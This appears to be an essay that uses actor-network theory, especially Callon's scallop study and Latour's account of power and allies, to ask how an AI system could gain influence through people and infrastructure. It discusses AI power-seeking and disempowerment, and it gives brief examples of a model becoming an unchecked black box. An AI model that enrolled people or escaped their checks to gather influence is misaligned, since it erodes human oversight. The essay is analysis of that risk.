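# Enrollment and translation: what actor-network theory says about AI systems gaining influence

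## The question: power gained through others, and the worry about AI

According to actor-network theory (ANT), an approach in the social sciences, actors become powerful by getting other people and things to act for them. Its founders developed it from about 1980 to explain how scientists, engineers and firms succeed or fail. The theory bears on artificial intelligence because an AI system is a program, and people who fear advanced AI and people who find the fear overblown can agree that any large influence it gains has to come through people, organizations, software and machines. An AI system can produce text, send commands to other software and operate equipment that somebody has connected it to, but it cannot by itself string a power cable or guard a door.

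Writers on AI risk worry that a system could gain so much influence in this way that humans could no longer take it back. They use the term "power-seeking" for an AI system's pursuit of resources, options or control as a means to its goals. Many argue that it follows from instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means. They most fear disempowerment, a condition in which humanity has permanently lost the ability to decide its own future.

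Arguments of this kind explain why a system might pursue influence. They also need to explain how other parties come to supply it, which is almost entirely what ANT is about. The question is whether ANT models how an AI system could accumulate influence through people and infrastructure, the danger these arguments describe.

### Where the theory came from

Science and technology studies examines how scientists and engineers work, how they settle what counts as a fact, and how their products change the world. The field took its modern shape in the late 1970s, when a group of researchers began to watch scientists at work, often as anthropologists would and preferably during a controversy (Lezaun 2017, *Actor-Network Theory*). Bruno Latour, a French philosopher turned anthropologist, was one of them. He and Steve Woolgar studied the Salk Institute, a research laboratory in La Jolla, California,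 and published *Laboratory Life: The Social Construction of Scientific Facts* in 1979. They removed the word "social" from the second edition's subtitle in 1986 because they reasoned that it no longer meant anything if it applied to everything that went on in a laboratory.

From 1980 Latour worked in Paris with Michel Callon, an engineer turned economist, at a sociology center inside the École des Mines, an engineering school. Lezaun thinks the location mattered because it kept the two men close to the Parisian sociology establishment, then under the influence of Pierre Bourdieu, without making them part of it. John Law, a British sociologist, is usually counted as the third founder of actor-network theory.

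*The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) retells one of Callon's early cases. In 1973 the French electricity company EDF proposed an electric vehicle. Its plan specified both the car's technical features and the society in which people would drive it, and gave everybody a role. Renault would build the bodywork, and ministries, local transport authorities and scientists would make their own contributions. Renault then abandoned its role and pursued its own vision of the car industry. The project was reduced to a commercial vehicle with lead-acid batteries and limited use. EDF had power over the project only while the others kept to their roles.

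Callon wrote up the case in 1980. According to Lancaster University's *ANT Resource* (2000), an annotated bibliography of the field, he took the term "translation" in that paper from the philosopher Michel Serres. In ANT, translation is the process by which one actor redefines what others want, draws them into its project and comes to speak for them. A year later, in "Unscrewing the Big Leviathan", Callon and Latour argued that states and corporations do not differ in kind from small actors and that sociologists should analyze both in the same terms. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), though, Latour dates the real start of ANT to three somewhat later texts, one each by himself, Callon and Law, which brought microbes, scallops, rocks and ships into social theory in a new way.

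According to Mladenović and Prodanović, the name "actor-network theory" caught on only in the early 1990s, and Latour disliked it. He kept it because someone told him that the initials, ANT, suited a short-sighted, hard-working creature that follows trails.

Latour wanted a new theory because he thought most sociologists take society as given and use it to explain other things, as when they say a law passes or a technology spreads because of "social factors". He thought the analyst should instead explain society itself, through the ties that people and things form with one another, many of them technical, legal or biological.

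### Actor, actant, network, symmetry

In ordinary speech, an actor is a person, or perhaps an organization, with a purpose. In ANT, an actor doesn't need a purpose. Latour mentions the people quarantined during the SARS outbreak, who could no longer meet parents and partners as before because a small virus had mutated. A good account of those weeks would have to include the virus, even though it had no plan. ANT counts it as an actor because it changed what others did.

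Because "actor" still sounds human, Callon and Latour often wrote "actant" instead, a word they took from A. J. Greimas's semiotics, or theory of signs and stories. An actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others do. The analyst learns what an actant is by watching what it does when someone tests it. Latour, in *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, gives the example of a pad of cotton. People at a laboratory bench, who do not yet know its properties, first find that it absorbs water. They then name it "hydrophilic", and from then on absorbing water seems to follow from what cotton is. AI testing follows a similar order, though the comparison is not Latour's. Engineers run a model on a set of tasks and only then speak of its "capability", as if the model had always had it.

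"Network" has caused more confusion than any other word in the theory. *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, reports that British readers tended to take it to mean "social network", a set of already formed individuals and the connections between them. Callon and Latour meant a changing set of relations that forms and alters the actors within it. The essay gives the example of a drug molecule, which no drug company sells alone and which has different properties in a pure sample, a tablet, a glass of water and a patient's body. *Actor Network Theory and Material Semiotics* (Law, 2009) extends the point, treating machines, animals, ideas, organizations and even inequalities as products of such relations.

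Latour later suggested that "worknet" would have been a better word than "network". In *On the Difficulty of Being an ANT* (2005), a dialogue between a student and a professor, the student is delighted to find that the executives he studies form a powerful network. The professor is unimpressed, because the importance of a connection depends on what sort of action passes from one party to the next. Likewise, we can infer little about an AI system's influence from the number of computers or users it can reach until somebody shows what those connections make people and machines do.

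Generalized symmetry is the rule that the analyst describes human and non-human actors in the same vocabulary. Latour's essay on the "missing masses" illustrates it with a seat belt. One driver fastens the belt out of habit, while another has a car whose sensor enforces the rule. A policeman at the roadside sees no difference, because in both cases the driver and car together obey the law. Latour asks whether the morality lies in the currents in the car's wiring or in those running down the driver's spine, and he declines to choose. This doesn't imply that belts or sensors think. The editors' introduction to a reprint of the essay says, roughly, that the material world resists us, and that nobody can simply order an engine to do a hundred miles to the gallon.

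The rule has had critics from the start. An older school, the sociology of scientific knowledge, already used "symmetry" to mean that the same kinds of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones. Two of its members, Harry Collins and Steve Yearley, objected in 1992 that ANT has no independent access to its non-human actors, because its researchers learn about microbes or scallops from scientists, usually those who won the argument. Callon and Latour replied, in Lezaun's summary, that they had never wanted to give social explanations of anything and were trying to explain society, of which things are a large part. That reply clarifies their aim but doesn't answer the objection. The exchange was not about AI, but the difficulty there is, if anything, worse, because much of what outsiders know about how a system behaves comes from the company that built it.

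### Three meanings of power

A harbor master who closes a port illustrates three senses of power. The first is the ability to bring something about, since she can shut the port. The second is control over others, since captains who would rather dock have to wait offshore. The third is an effect that arises when others comply. Radio operators pass on her order, pilots stay ashore, insurers refuse to cover a ship that ignores it, and captains drop anchor. If the radio fails and the pilots go out anyway, ships come in even though her title and legal authority haven't changed.

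AI risk arguments mostly use "power" to mean ability or control. Latour treated power as an effect, so the analyst cannot use it as an explanation and has to find out what all the others did and why. *The power of associations* (1986) starts from a paradox. An actor who has power but does nothing with it is powerless, because nothing happens. When an actor exerts power, other people perform the action. Power is therefore not a possession that makes things happen by itself.

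Latour treats power as a consequence of collective action and never as its cause, because explaining obedience by power is circular. If we say the captains wait because the harbor master has control over them, our only evidence of her control is that they wait. "Control" only renames the waiting, as "hydrophilic" renames what the cotton did. To explain the waiting, we would have to follow the order along the chain of people who handled it and find out why each of them passed it on, because each had their own purposes and could have dropped or altered it. Since power is a consequence of what others do, nobody can store it. Compliance has to be won again each time, unless something holds it in place between occasions.

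Material things very often hold this kind of power in place. In a study of Portuguese expansion, summarized by Mladenović and Prodanović, Law asks how a small kingdom controlled trade and territory on the far side of an ocean. He credits a combination of ships, navigational instruments, sailors' knowledge, winds, currents, guns and royal support. The planners needed elements that would keep their shape far from home, which Law calls "documents, devices, and drilled people".

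In *Notes on the Theory of the Actor-Network* (1992), Law writes that Napoleons are no different in kind from small-time hustlers, nor is IBM from a whelk-stall. If some actors are larger than others, he argues, the analyst should study how they got that way. This part of the theory is the most relevant to the worry about AI because it does not take a strong actor's strength for granted.

Latour's argument is persuasive as an explanation of an actor's influence over others, but it doesn't rule out ability in the ordinary sense. Engineers can test whether a model writes working code before anybody relies on the code. The argument is less satisfying for people who want to criticize domination. Mladenović and Prodanović, who are sympathetic to ANT, find its treatment of power and inequality underdeveloped and would combine it with critical social theory. Latour's definition also fits poorly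 with a fear about the future, because it counts an actor as powerful only once others comply.

### An application the founders did not make

Callon, Latour and Law built actor-network theory to describe scientists, engineers and firms. The studies in Lancaster University's bibliography cover an electric car, Pasteur, scallop fishing, a water pump in Zimbabwe and the running of a large laboratory. The little work that applies the theory to AI power-seeking is recent, and consists mainly of a 2026 redefinition that drops goals from "power-seeking" and applies the term to present-day chatbots. No published work supports most of the steps from the theory to a claim about AI influence, so those steps are inferences.

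There is some reason to think that actor-network theory (ANT) can be applied to AI. Latour concedes that conventional sociology works well where things change slowly. He says ANT is for situations in which innovations multiply, the boundaries of groups are uncertain and the list of relevant entities keeps changing. That describes AI fairly well since the first popular chatbots. He also proposes a test for work in the tradition. It must treat non-humans as more than screens onto which people project meanings, but it must not reduce them to links in a chain of natural causes. People arguing about AI in public tend to describe it as either a mere tool or a scheming mind. An analyst who followed Latour's test could leave that choice open and record what a given system gets others to do.

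But the professor in Latour's dialogue also insists that ANT is a method, "and mostly a negative one at that", which doesn't specify the shape of what it describes. Risk arguments are predictions, so a method for describing networks after the fact may be a poor way to judge which networks an AI system is likely to build.

Much depends on who does the enrolling, meaning who gets others to accept roles that fit together. One view is that an AI system can do it, by drawing people, firms and machines into arrangements in which they act for it. Another is that companies and rulers do it, and that the AI system is among the things they enroll. A third is that no account of networks can replace an account of goals, because we can't tell whether a system will keep gathering influence once people try to stop it without knowing its goals.

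## How three researchers enrolled scallops and fishermen

Callon (1986) gave the standard account of enrollment in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, a study of scallop fishing in St Brieuc Bay, on the north coast of Brittany. The study follows three marine biologists who set out to restock the bay, and it draws on their articles and reports, records of meetings and about twenty interviews. For a short time the biologists spoke for the scallops, the fishermen and their own scientific colleagues. Then the larvae stopped settling in the nets, and the fishermen raided the stock.

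### The bay and the Brest conference

French shoppers buy far more scallops at Christmas than at other times, even though prices are very high then. In the early 1970s fishermen caught them in three places: along the coast of Normandy, in the roadstead of Brest and in St Brieuc Bay. The Brest fishery had almost disappeared. Starfish preyed on the scallops, a run of hard winters cooled the water, and the boats dredged all year round, which left the animals no time to reproduce. St Brieuc had fewer predators, and its boats stayed in port for half the year because the scallops there lose their coral, the bright roe that fishermen believed customers wanted, in spring and summer. But catches were falling there too, and the fishermen's representatives feared that the bay would lose its fishery as Brest nearly had.

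In 1972 scientists and representatives of the fishing community met in Brest to discuss whether they could increase scallop production through farming. Three researchers from CNEXO, a new public body for the study and use of marine resources, had seen this done on a trip to Japan. Japanese growers hung collectors in the sea, where larvae attached themselves and grew out of reach of predators. Once the young scallops were large enough, the growers scattered them on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later.

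Nobody at the conference could say whether this would work in Brittany. Scientists had hardly studied how scallops develop, and the fishermen had seen only the adults that came up in their dredges.

### One question that concerned everybody

The Japanese growers raised a different species, so the researchers asked whether larvae of the local one, *Pecten maximus*, anchor themselves to anything. They also wanted to know when the larvae change form, how fast the young grow and whether enough larvae would anchor to restock the bay, but none of that would help if the larvae didn't anchor.

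The researchers gained influence because their reports went beyond asking a question about scallops and also described the other parties and what those parties needed. They wrote that the fishermen would fish to the last scallop and ruin themselves, but understood their long-term interests well enough to favor restocking. They described their scientific colleagues as ignorant about scallops and eager to learn. They supposed that the scallops could anchor and would do well in a shelter. They presented themselves as basic researchers who wanted to study a neglected species and also hoped to make the fishermen's lives easier.

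Callon calls this problematization, which means defining other actors and their problems in a way that makes oneself necessary to the solution. In the researchers' account, every party had a goal and an obstacle. Predators threatened the scallops, the fishermen endangered themselves by seeking quick profit, and the colleagues had no observations of larvae in the open sea. Each could overcome its obstacle only by learning how larvae anchor and supporting the people who were trying to find out. The anchorage question thus became an obligatory passage point, meaning a place, question or actor that others must go through to get what they want. This also made the three researchers indispensable, because they had posed the question.

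Callon stresses that the researchers could make their argument without knowing why the scallops or the fishermen acted as they did. If the scallops are to survive, whatever mechanism drives them, and if the fishermen want to protect their future income, whatever their reasons, then both need the question of anchorage answered.

At this stage the alliance was only a proposal. The fishermen had not shown that they cared about the long term, and nobody had yet seen a larva anchor in the bay.

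### Nets, meetings and rival ties

The researchers had rivals for the scallops and the fishermen. Starfish preyed on the larvae the researchers hoped to raise, and the fishermen they saw as partners in restocking also had a catch to sell at Christmas. Callon uses the word *interessement* for the devices that hold an actor in a proposed role by weakening its links to rivals. He derives it from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between.

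He describes it as a triangle. A wants to keep B in a certain role. Others (C, D and E) have links to B, or might form them, that would pull B into different roles, so A puts something between them and B. A may have to use force if B's other ties are strong, though a simple request may be enough if B is already inclined to go along. B usually changes in the process, because what B is and wants depends partly on which ties survive.

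For the scallops, the researchers hung collectors on towlines held in place by floats and anchors. Each collector had a fine-meshed bag with a support inside that larvae could attach to. Water and larvae could drift in, but the growing scallops couldn't get out and predators couldn't reach them. The larvae needed this protection because they have no shell. In the triangle, the researchers are A and the larvae are B. The bag cuts the larvae's links to the starfish that would eat them, the currents that would sweep them away and the dredges that would crush them.

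The towline also tested the researchers' guess that the local species was much like its Japanese relative. If it wasn't, the bags they had hung in the sea would stay empty.

The researchers used other devices to win people over. They held many meetings with the fishermen's representatives, showed them graphs of the collapsing stock and promoted the Japanese results. They gave conference talks and published papers for their colleagues, always arguing that the literature contained almost nothing about an animal of growing economic importance. They dealt only with the leaders of the fishermen's professional organizations and did not try to convince the whole fleet, which later hurt them badly.

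### Bargaining over the first larvae

Interessement can fail no matter how good the device is. When it succeeds, the result is enrollment (spelled "enrolment" in Callon's translated text). At St Brieuc, enrollment took a long series of adjustments, mostly to the equipment.

The researchers set out six towlines, and four worked properly before, as they put it, "different variables intervened". The tides caused the first trouble, and the researchers found that larvae anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the currents were weakest. Parasites also upset the results, as did what the researchers called visitors, which shifted the lines and tangled the collectors. The young scallops let go of their supports when the lines moved or the collectors rubbed together. More larvae anchored within five meters of the seabed than higher up, perhaps because they sink until they hit an obstacle.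 Scallops grew more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, which packed together and kept water from flowing through. After each finding, the researchers could move the lines or change their materials.

Callon describes all this as negotiation with the scallops, and at one point he has the researchers ask the larvae where they would like to be caught. He warns in his notes against taking this as anthropomorphism. He doesn't care whether scallops' behavior comes from their genes or from a divine plan. Generalized symmetry requires him to use the same vocabulary for larvae and people, and "negotiation" lets him describe a series of mutual adjustments without saying what goes on inside either party.

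The three researchers negotiated with their scientific colleagues in the everyday sense of the word. Some collectors had caught nothing, and the totals never reached Japanese levels. How many larvae had to anchor before a biologist could say that the species anchors depended on what other biologists would accept. The colleagues were willing to accept the numbers if the researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted the result, if imperfectly. The researchers agreed, remarking drily that people tend to come forward with what they already knew once somebody else has done the work.

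The fishermen's representatives watched with some amusement and were ready to accept whatever the specialists concluded, without bargaining. Callon counts this as enrollment too, alongside force against the predators, lures for the larvae and a deal with the colleagues. At the time it must have looked like the easiest part of the project. In hindsight, the fishermen had given up nothing and tested nothing, so the researchers could infer very little from their consent about how they would act once there were scallops to catch.

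### From larvae to curves

The researchers had so far dealt with only a few larvae, a few delegates and the few colleagues who came to conferences. To restock a bay, they needed to speak for all the scallops and fishermen. Mobilization means making a few representatives stand for many, so that a spokesperson can act for them all.

Callon compares the procedure to an election. Fishermen vote, someone counts the ballots, and the winning delegates speak for fishermen who are not in the room. In the bay, each larva that anchored counted as a vote for the claim that the species anchors. The researchers took the collectors to their laboratory in Brest, where they removed and counted the larvae while colleagues watched closely, much as scrutineers watch a ballot count.

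With both the larvae and the fishermen, somebody generalizes from a few to many and has to trust that the rest resemble those few. Philosophers of science call this step induction when it concerns animals, and political scientists call it representation when it concerns people, although larvae don't choose their representatives.

The researchers could not bring the bay into a lecture hall, so they counted larvae and put the numbers into tables and curves on paper, which they could carry, copy and show. The fishermen had elected delegates, and the researchers reported the delegates' views in the same hall. A small group discussed some diagrams in an amphitheater at the Oceanographic Centre of Brest, and in doing so made commitments on behalf of huge numbers of scallops and many absent people. About a hundred larvae had been enough to convince the audience. Callon dates the meeting to November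 1974, but the conference paper he quotes in his notes is from October 1973.

Callon thinks speaking for others begins with silencing them. If all the fishermen had been in the hall, or everyone there could have watched the seabed, nobody would have needed three researchers to explain what the fishermen wanted and what the scallops did. The three were influential because people at the meeting had access to the fishermen and the scallops only through them.

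### Empty collectors and a Christmas Eve raid

The researchers repeated the experiment in the following years but found no larvae on the collectors. They blamed the water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Callon attributes these explanations to them without endorsing them. The first anchorages may have been an accident. Whatever the reason, the hundred larvae no longer represented the bay's scallops.

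Meanwhile, the first larvae had grown into scallops. The researchers had gathered them on the seabed in an area protected by a concrete belt, to help replenish the stock. One Christmas Eve, within two years of the first anchorages, a crowd of fishermen went out and fished them. Their elected representatives had backed the restocking plan without reservation. The fishermen had never spoken against it, and they gave no explanation that night.

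Callon calls both events dissidence, meaning that enrolled actors, or those they stand for, refuse to keep to their roles. He treats the events as the same kind because in both, a group did not behave as its representatives had led everyone to expect. The researchers had taken anchored larvae as representatives of the scallops and elected delegates as representatives of the fishermen. He compares this to union members reacting with silent indignation to a deal their negotiators have made. For him, whether a spokesperson is representative is a practical question, settled by what the represented people or animals do next.

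The comparison shows how much the researchers had relied on small samples, but it omits that only the fishermen could have knowingly broken an agreement. The researchers also responded differently to the two failures, modifying the collectors for the scallops and starting a large campaign to educate and inform the fishermen. Describing both failures in the same terms can't explain why they needed different responses.

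By then the doubt had spread to the researchers' colleagues, the director of their laboratory, and the organizations that had agreed to pay for the experiment. If larvae could not be relied on to anchor, it was no longer clear that anyone had to address the anchorage question to get what they wanted.

Callon ends his detailed story there, but elsewhere in the paper he mentions that about ten years after the conference there was certified knowledge about scallops, a community of specialists who studied them, and an organized group of fishermen in the bay with privileges to defend. By 1984 a fisherman cleared some £25,000 a year working five hours a week in a six-month season. Callon credits the alliances for this income. He doesn't show how the alliances recovered from the empty collectors and the raid, so we learn much more from the study about how enrollment fails than about how it lasts.

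### Power that has to be kept up

At the height of their influence, the three researchers could commit a whole bay to a research program. They held no office that entitled them to do this, and they could not compel anyone. Their influence consisted of larvae anchoring in bags, colleagues accepting a count and delegates not objecting. When these stopped, the researchers lost their influence, although they were as competent and well informed as before. Callon concludes that to understand power is to describe how actors come to be defined, linked together and obliged to stay faithful to their alliances. This agrees with Latour's view that power is a consequence of what others do, and it also shows how the alliances had to be maintained. Each generation of larvae had to anchor again, and the fishermen had to stay away from the protected stock every day of the season.

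Some of the alliances were more secure than others. A net held the larvae in place, but the fishermen were bound only by their delegates' promises, and most had never promised anything themselves. Much of Latour's account of commands and machines is about how to replace a promise with something sturdier.

Callon's account is hard to use for prediction. He suggests that no one could have guessed at the start that the anchorage of larvae would affect the fishermen, and says such connections become visible and plausible only after the event. The same could be said of the raid. An observer in November 1974 could not have used the four moments to predict which of the researchers' allies would desert first.

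### Where the story starts

The study begins with three researchers who have already decided to act. Callon calls them its *primum movens*, or first mover, and says their background and reasons for acting matter little at this stage. He then follows them and includes only the actors they bring in themselves.

One of Callon's rules of method, agnosticism, partly explains this choice. Sociologists of science already stayed neutral about whether a scientific claim was true. Callon extends that neutrality to what the actors say about society, including themselves and one another. He therefore never says the researchers were wrong to believe in anchorage or in a body of fishermen with shared long-term interests. The identities of all parties were in dispute at the time, so an observer who settled them in advance would be taking a side.

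The rule guards well against hindsight. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the researchers' motives, because an observer can report what people wanted, and how sure anyone was of it, without passing judgment. Latour (1999) acknowledges that critics have often called actor-network theory managerial and Machiavellian, although he thinks their criticism is misplaced. The scallop study suggests why they make it. The study describes the bay from the researchers' point of view and reports the raid without any fisherman's account of why he went out. Callon explains the motive in one sentence, borrowing from Keynes the idea that people prefer immediate satisfaction to a hypothetical later reward.

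Other motives would fit the same facts. Each fisherman may have expected the others to take the catch if he stayed at home, or the men may never have agreed with their delegates. A patrol boat might have solved the first problem but would have done little about the second. The researchers needed to know what the fishermen wanted in order to know what would have kept them in their role. The aims of whoever starts the enrollment matter for the same reason. Leaving them out does little harm when three biologists want to restock a bay, but it is a serious omission when an AI system starts the enrollment and people disagree about its aims, a case Callon did not consider.

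### Can anyone negotiate with a scallop?

Collins and Yearley (1992) made the best-known attack on the study in *Epistemological chicken*. They criticized Callon's scallop study and a paper by Latour on automatic door closers for bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. Naturalism here means using nature itself to explain why scientists believe what they do, and technical determinism means using machines to explain how people behave. Sociologists of science had spent some twenty years getting away from both. Collins's rule, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* discusses, was to treat the natural world as if it did not affect our perception of it. A sociologist who follows that rule has to explain scientific beliefs by what scientists do with and to one another.

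The St Brieuc study is an easy test of their complaint that the theory has no access of its own to non-human actors. Callon worked from documents and interviews, and he learned about currents, parasites and the depth at which larvae settle from a conference paper by the researchers he was studying. Yet he concludes that establishing that larvae anchor took the complicity of the scallops as much as that of the fishermen. If by "the scallops" he means the scallops as the biologists described them, he has written a study of biologists, and a sociologist like Collins could accept most of it. If he means the animals in the bay, he is making a claim about marine biology on the authority of one party to the dispute.

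He writes in his notes that only the various actors' definitions of the scallops' conduct matter, which supports the first reading. But the conclusion holds only on the second, because a description of the scallops cannot cause a collector to be empty.

In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, published in the same volume, Callon and Latour (1992) replied that their own research program offered the only way out of the quandary Collins and Yearley had put themselves in. Callon had already given much of the reasoning in the scallop paper. A sociologist who may not appeal to nature has to appeal to society, and so explains the end of a dispute by norms, classes or interests. But sociologists argue about these at least as much as biologists argue about larvae. Callon saw no reason to treat one uncertain subject as settled and use it to explain another. He preferred to show how the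 facts about scallops and the group called "the fishermen of St Brieuc" took shape together.

This is a fair answer to the demand for a purely social explanation. An account of St Brieuc in which the larvae make no difference can't easily explain the later years, when everyone involved wanted full collectors and nobody got them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about access. Callon needed no special expertise to report that the collectors were empty and that this wrecked the researchers' plans, but he had only the biologists' word for why they were empty. He was better placed with the fishermen, because a sociologist can ask a man why he went out on Christmas Eve and compare his answer with what the delegates and the researchers say about him.

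## How small actors grow large: Latour on commands, alliances and machines

The three St Brieuc biologists lost their allies within a few years, whereas some states and companies keep millions of people in their roles for generations. The founders of actor-network theory wanted to explain this difference without assuming that a state is inherently stronger than three biologists. They argued that an actor grows by finding ways to avoid repeatedly renegotiating the same matters, and that most of those ways involve objects.

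### Sitting on black boxes

In 1651, Thomas Hobbes imagined a crowd of equals ending their quarrels by letting one man, the Leviathan, speak for them all. This man is no different from the others, and he becomes large only because everyone agrees that his words count as theirs. Latour and Callon (1981), in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, took this as a pattern for how any large actor comes about. In a passage that *Networks* reproduces, they complained that sociologists too often change their framework when they turn from a small actor to a large one. For example, a sociologist may explain what a shopkeeper does by her calculations and friendships, but explain what a supermarket chain does by "market forces", even though people at the chain also calculate and have friends.

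Latour and Callon use baboons to show why agreement, which Hobbes relied on, isn't enough to create a Leviathan. They drew on the work of primatologists such as Shirley Strum, who watched baboons in Kenya. The animals work on their social ties all day, grooming and threatening each other and keeping track of who is sitting next to whom. A male who gains an ally in the morning may have to win him over again by the afternoon, because he has only his body and his social skill to hold the alliance together. Baboons come closer than people do to a society made purely of social ties, yet no baboon becomes a Leviathan. People also have contracts, uniforms, walls and account books, which keep working after those who agreed on them have left.

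ANT uses the term "black box" for an arrangement so settled that others use it without reopening what is inside. Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, takes the term from cyberneticians, who study control systems. When machinery is too complex to draw, they draw a box instead and note only its inputs and outputs. The more relations an actor can put into such boxes, the larger it grows. A macro-actor, such as a ministry or a large firm, is a small actor sitting on many of them. A finance minister can raise a tax in an afternoon because she can take for granted that the currency will hold, that payroll clerks will deduct the money and that the courts will back the clerks.

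Black boxes can reopen. *Pandora's Hope* (Latour, 1999) gives the example of an overhead projector, which a lecturer barely notices until it breaks down. Repairers then gather around it, and the single object becomes a lens, a bulb and many other parts, any of which might be at fault.

A rival may open the boxes on purpose, as Renault did when it abandoned its role in EDF's electric car project. EDF had forecast that electrochemical generators would replace the internal combustion engine, and it planned for users with new demands while ignoring traditional motorists. If everybody had accepted the forecast, the Compagnie Générale d'Electricité, an equipment maker, would have supplied the motor and batteries, and Renault, one of the largest industrial firms in France, would have become a subcontractor. Renault's engineers disputed the performance of the batteries and doubted that the public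 was tired of petrol cars, though EDF had treated both points as settled. Once those questions were open again, EDF could no longer speak with authority about the future of driving.

The example fits the theory well, but it also shows how hard the theory would be to refute. Renault had factories, dealers and customers as well as arguments, and Latour and Callon can count all of these as Renault's black boxes. Because nobody can count the boxes beforehand, it is tempting to conclude afterward that the winner must have had more.

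Still, the idea points to something people can observe. Its founders did not apply it to AI, but doing so suggests watching what people stop checking. Suppose a language model drafts a hospital's discharge letters. At first the doctors read and correct each letter, and a year later they sign without reading. Even if the model has not changed, it now has a larger part in deciding what patients are told, because the doctors treat it as a black box.

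### Who carries a command

An actor on top of many boxes still has to get others to do things. In *The power of associations*, Latour illustrates his paradox about power with Amin Gemayel, president of Lebanon during its civil war. Gemayel officially had power over the country, but very few people acted on his orders, so in practice he was powerless. When people do obey a president, he has only signed a sheet of paper, and soldiers and clerks carry out the order.

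People usually get around the paradox by imagining that the order carries the president's power with it. Latour calls this the diffusion model and compares it to the physics of a moving body. In this model, the source gives the order an initial push, and the order keeps moving by inertia until something slows it down. An observer who thinks this way credits the source's power when an order arrives and has to explain only the failures, which they attribute to friction such as bad communications, stupidity or people with an interest in resisting.

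In the translation model, an order has no inertia and moves only when somebody moves it. Each person who handles it may change it, add to it, divert it or use it for their own purposes. Latour compares the order to the ball in a rugby match, where the first player to touch the ball contributes no more to its later movement than the fortieth. An order that travels far without changing is a rare achievement, so the observer has to explain why it succeeded.

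Suppose a health ministry orders hospitals to record every infection that patients catch on their wards. A hospital director passes the order on because she wants to keep her accreditation. The head nurse welcomes it because he hopes the figures will support his requests for more staff, and he adds a column for staffing levels. One ward finds the forms tedious and fills them in from memory at the end of the month. The minister sees the completed forms and concludes that hospitals do as he says. But the people who carried out his order acted for their own reasons, and the figures he receives are not quite the ones he ordered.

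On the diffusion model, a minister whose orders fail needs more force. On the translation model, he needs to know what the director, the nurse and the people on the ward want, because they will pass the order on or drop it. They may pass it on because of a threat, but the threat depends on another chain of people. If the director fears dismissal, for example, a personnel office has to be willing to dismiss her. Latour draws a conclusion about sociology as a whole: "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together."

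Applying the translation model to AI is again an inference from the theory. On this model, a persuasive text written by a machine spreads only when people have reasons to forward it, act on it or build it into a procedure, and some of them will alter it. The model also suggests that a chain becomes more dependable when its members have fewer projects of their own. If a program at the hospital copied infection data straight from the laboratory's records, the nurse could not add a column and the ward could not put off the forms.

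### Five ways to win allies

If each person in a chain acts for their own reasons, anyone who wants to gain influence has to give others reasons to act or change the reasons they already have. In the chapter on machines in *Science in Action*, Latour sets out five ways of doing this, which he calls translations of interests. The book's opening case illustrates most of them. In 1980 Tom West led a team at Data General, a company in Massachusetts, that was trying to build a computer nicknamed Eagle. The company had not planned to build it and had moved its research to North Carolina. West's boss had explicitly asked him not to start a new project in Massachusetts. West needed engineers, customers, chip makers and the marketing department, and he could command only a few of them.

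The easiest way to win allies is to offer them what they already want, but an actor who grows this way has to go where the allies want to go. The marketing experts said all their customers wanted a computer that would run their old software, so West decided to make Eagle fully compatible with the company's earlier machines. He lost some of his best engineers, who wanted to design something neat and new and despised the compatible design as a "kludge", or clumsy patchwork.

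The opposite of catering to others is asking them to give up their aims and adopt one's own. This seldom works, because people rarely leave a path that is still open to them. West's boss would not want a second research site just because West wanted one.

Offering people a detour is more promising. The newcomer tells them that they can't reach their goal directly but will get there if they help with something else first. They tend to agree if they can see that the usual road is closed and the new one is clearly marked and looks short. The St Brieuc biologists made the fishermen this kind of offer. The weakness of this strategy is that allies keep checking how long the detour is taking. West's team, for example, had worked for years on an earlier computer, EGO, before management cancelled it. By 1980 Eagle's debugging program was a year behind schedule, and a competitor, DEC, was selling many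 of its own VAX machines.

Allies can object that a detour is too long only if they remember their original goal, so an ambitious inventor also tries to shape their goals. Latour uses the example of George Eastman, the founder of Kodak. In the 1880s photography meant handling plates and chemicals, and few people besides professionals and devoted amateurs bothered with it. Eastman sold a simple camera already loaded with film, and his company did the developing. His customers were a new group who wanted only to press a button, and they had no earlier way of taking photographs to compare with his. An inventor can also shift people's goals so gradually that nobody can tell where the detour began.

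An actor is in the strongest position when it is indispensable. Others then have to go through it to get whatever they want, so nobody needs to persuade them. In 1985 John Whittaker, a visiting computer scientist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, wanted three-dimensional pictures of DNA and had no interest in Data General's internal quarrels. He switched on his Eclipse MV/8000, the commercial name for Eagle, and ran the programs he had written for it. Data General was not indispensable to everyone, since a laboratory starting from nothing could have bought a VAX. It was much harder to avoid for customers with years of software that ran only on its machines.

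These methods bring people in, but people who joined for different reasons may later leave for different reasons. Latour says that the inventor also has to tie the allies to one another, so that each keeps the others in place, and he defines a machine as an arrangement that does this. Eagle can be read in that way. Customers stayed because of their old software, their demand was beginning to interest the marketing department, and a project with that department's support was harder to cancel. The parts inside the cabinet also depended on one another. West had chosen a new type of chip, the PAL, and nobody was sure that its maker could deliver enough of them. Without the chips, the customers' loyalty and the engineers' nights of work would have been of little use.

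Once the parts and the people hold each other in place, users can treat the whole as a single closed box. Whittaker could give his computer no more thought than his furniture, partly because a maintenance man from Data General came every week to fix minor problems.

### The prince who counts only people

*The Prince for Machines as well as for Machinations* (Latour, 1988) compares a machine that holds its allies in check to a political plot. The paper is modeled on *The Prince*, the handbook on gaining and keeping power that Niccolò Machiavelli, a dismissed Florentine official, wrote in 1513. Machiavelli had long been a favorite in actor-network theory. *Reading:: The Prince* (Spinuzzi, 2004) notes that an early collection by Callon, Law and Arie Rip praised him as a sensible ethnographer who recorded how people behave instead of how they should.

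Most of Machiavelli's advice concerns unreliable allies. He thought men were ungrateful and fickle, and would promise a prince their lives while danger was far away but desert him when it came near. He thought mercenaries were worse, because an incompetent captain will lose the prince's war and a capable one will want power for himself. The prince therefore can never stop frightening some people, rewarding others and deceiving the rest, which puts him in much the same situation as the male baboon.

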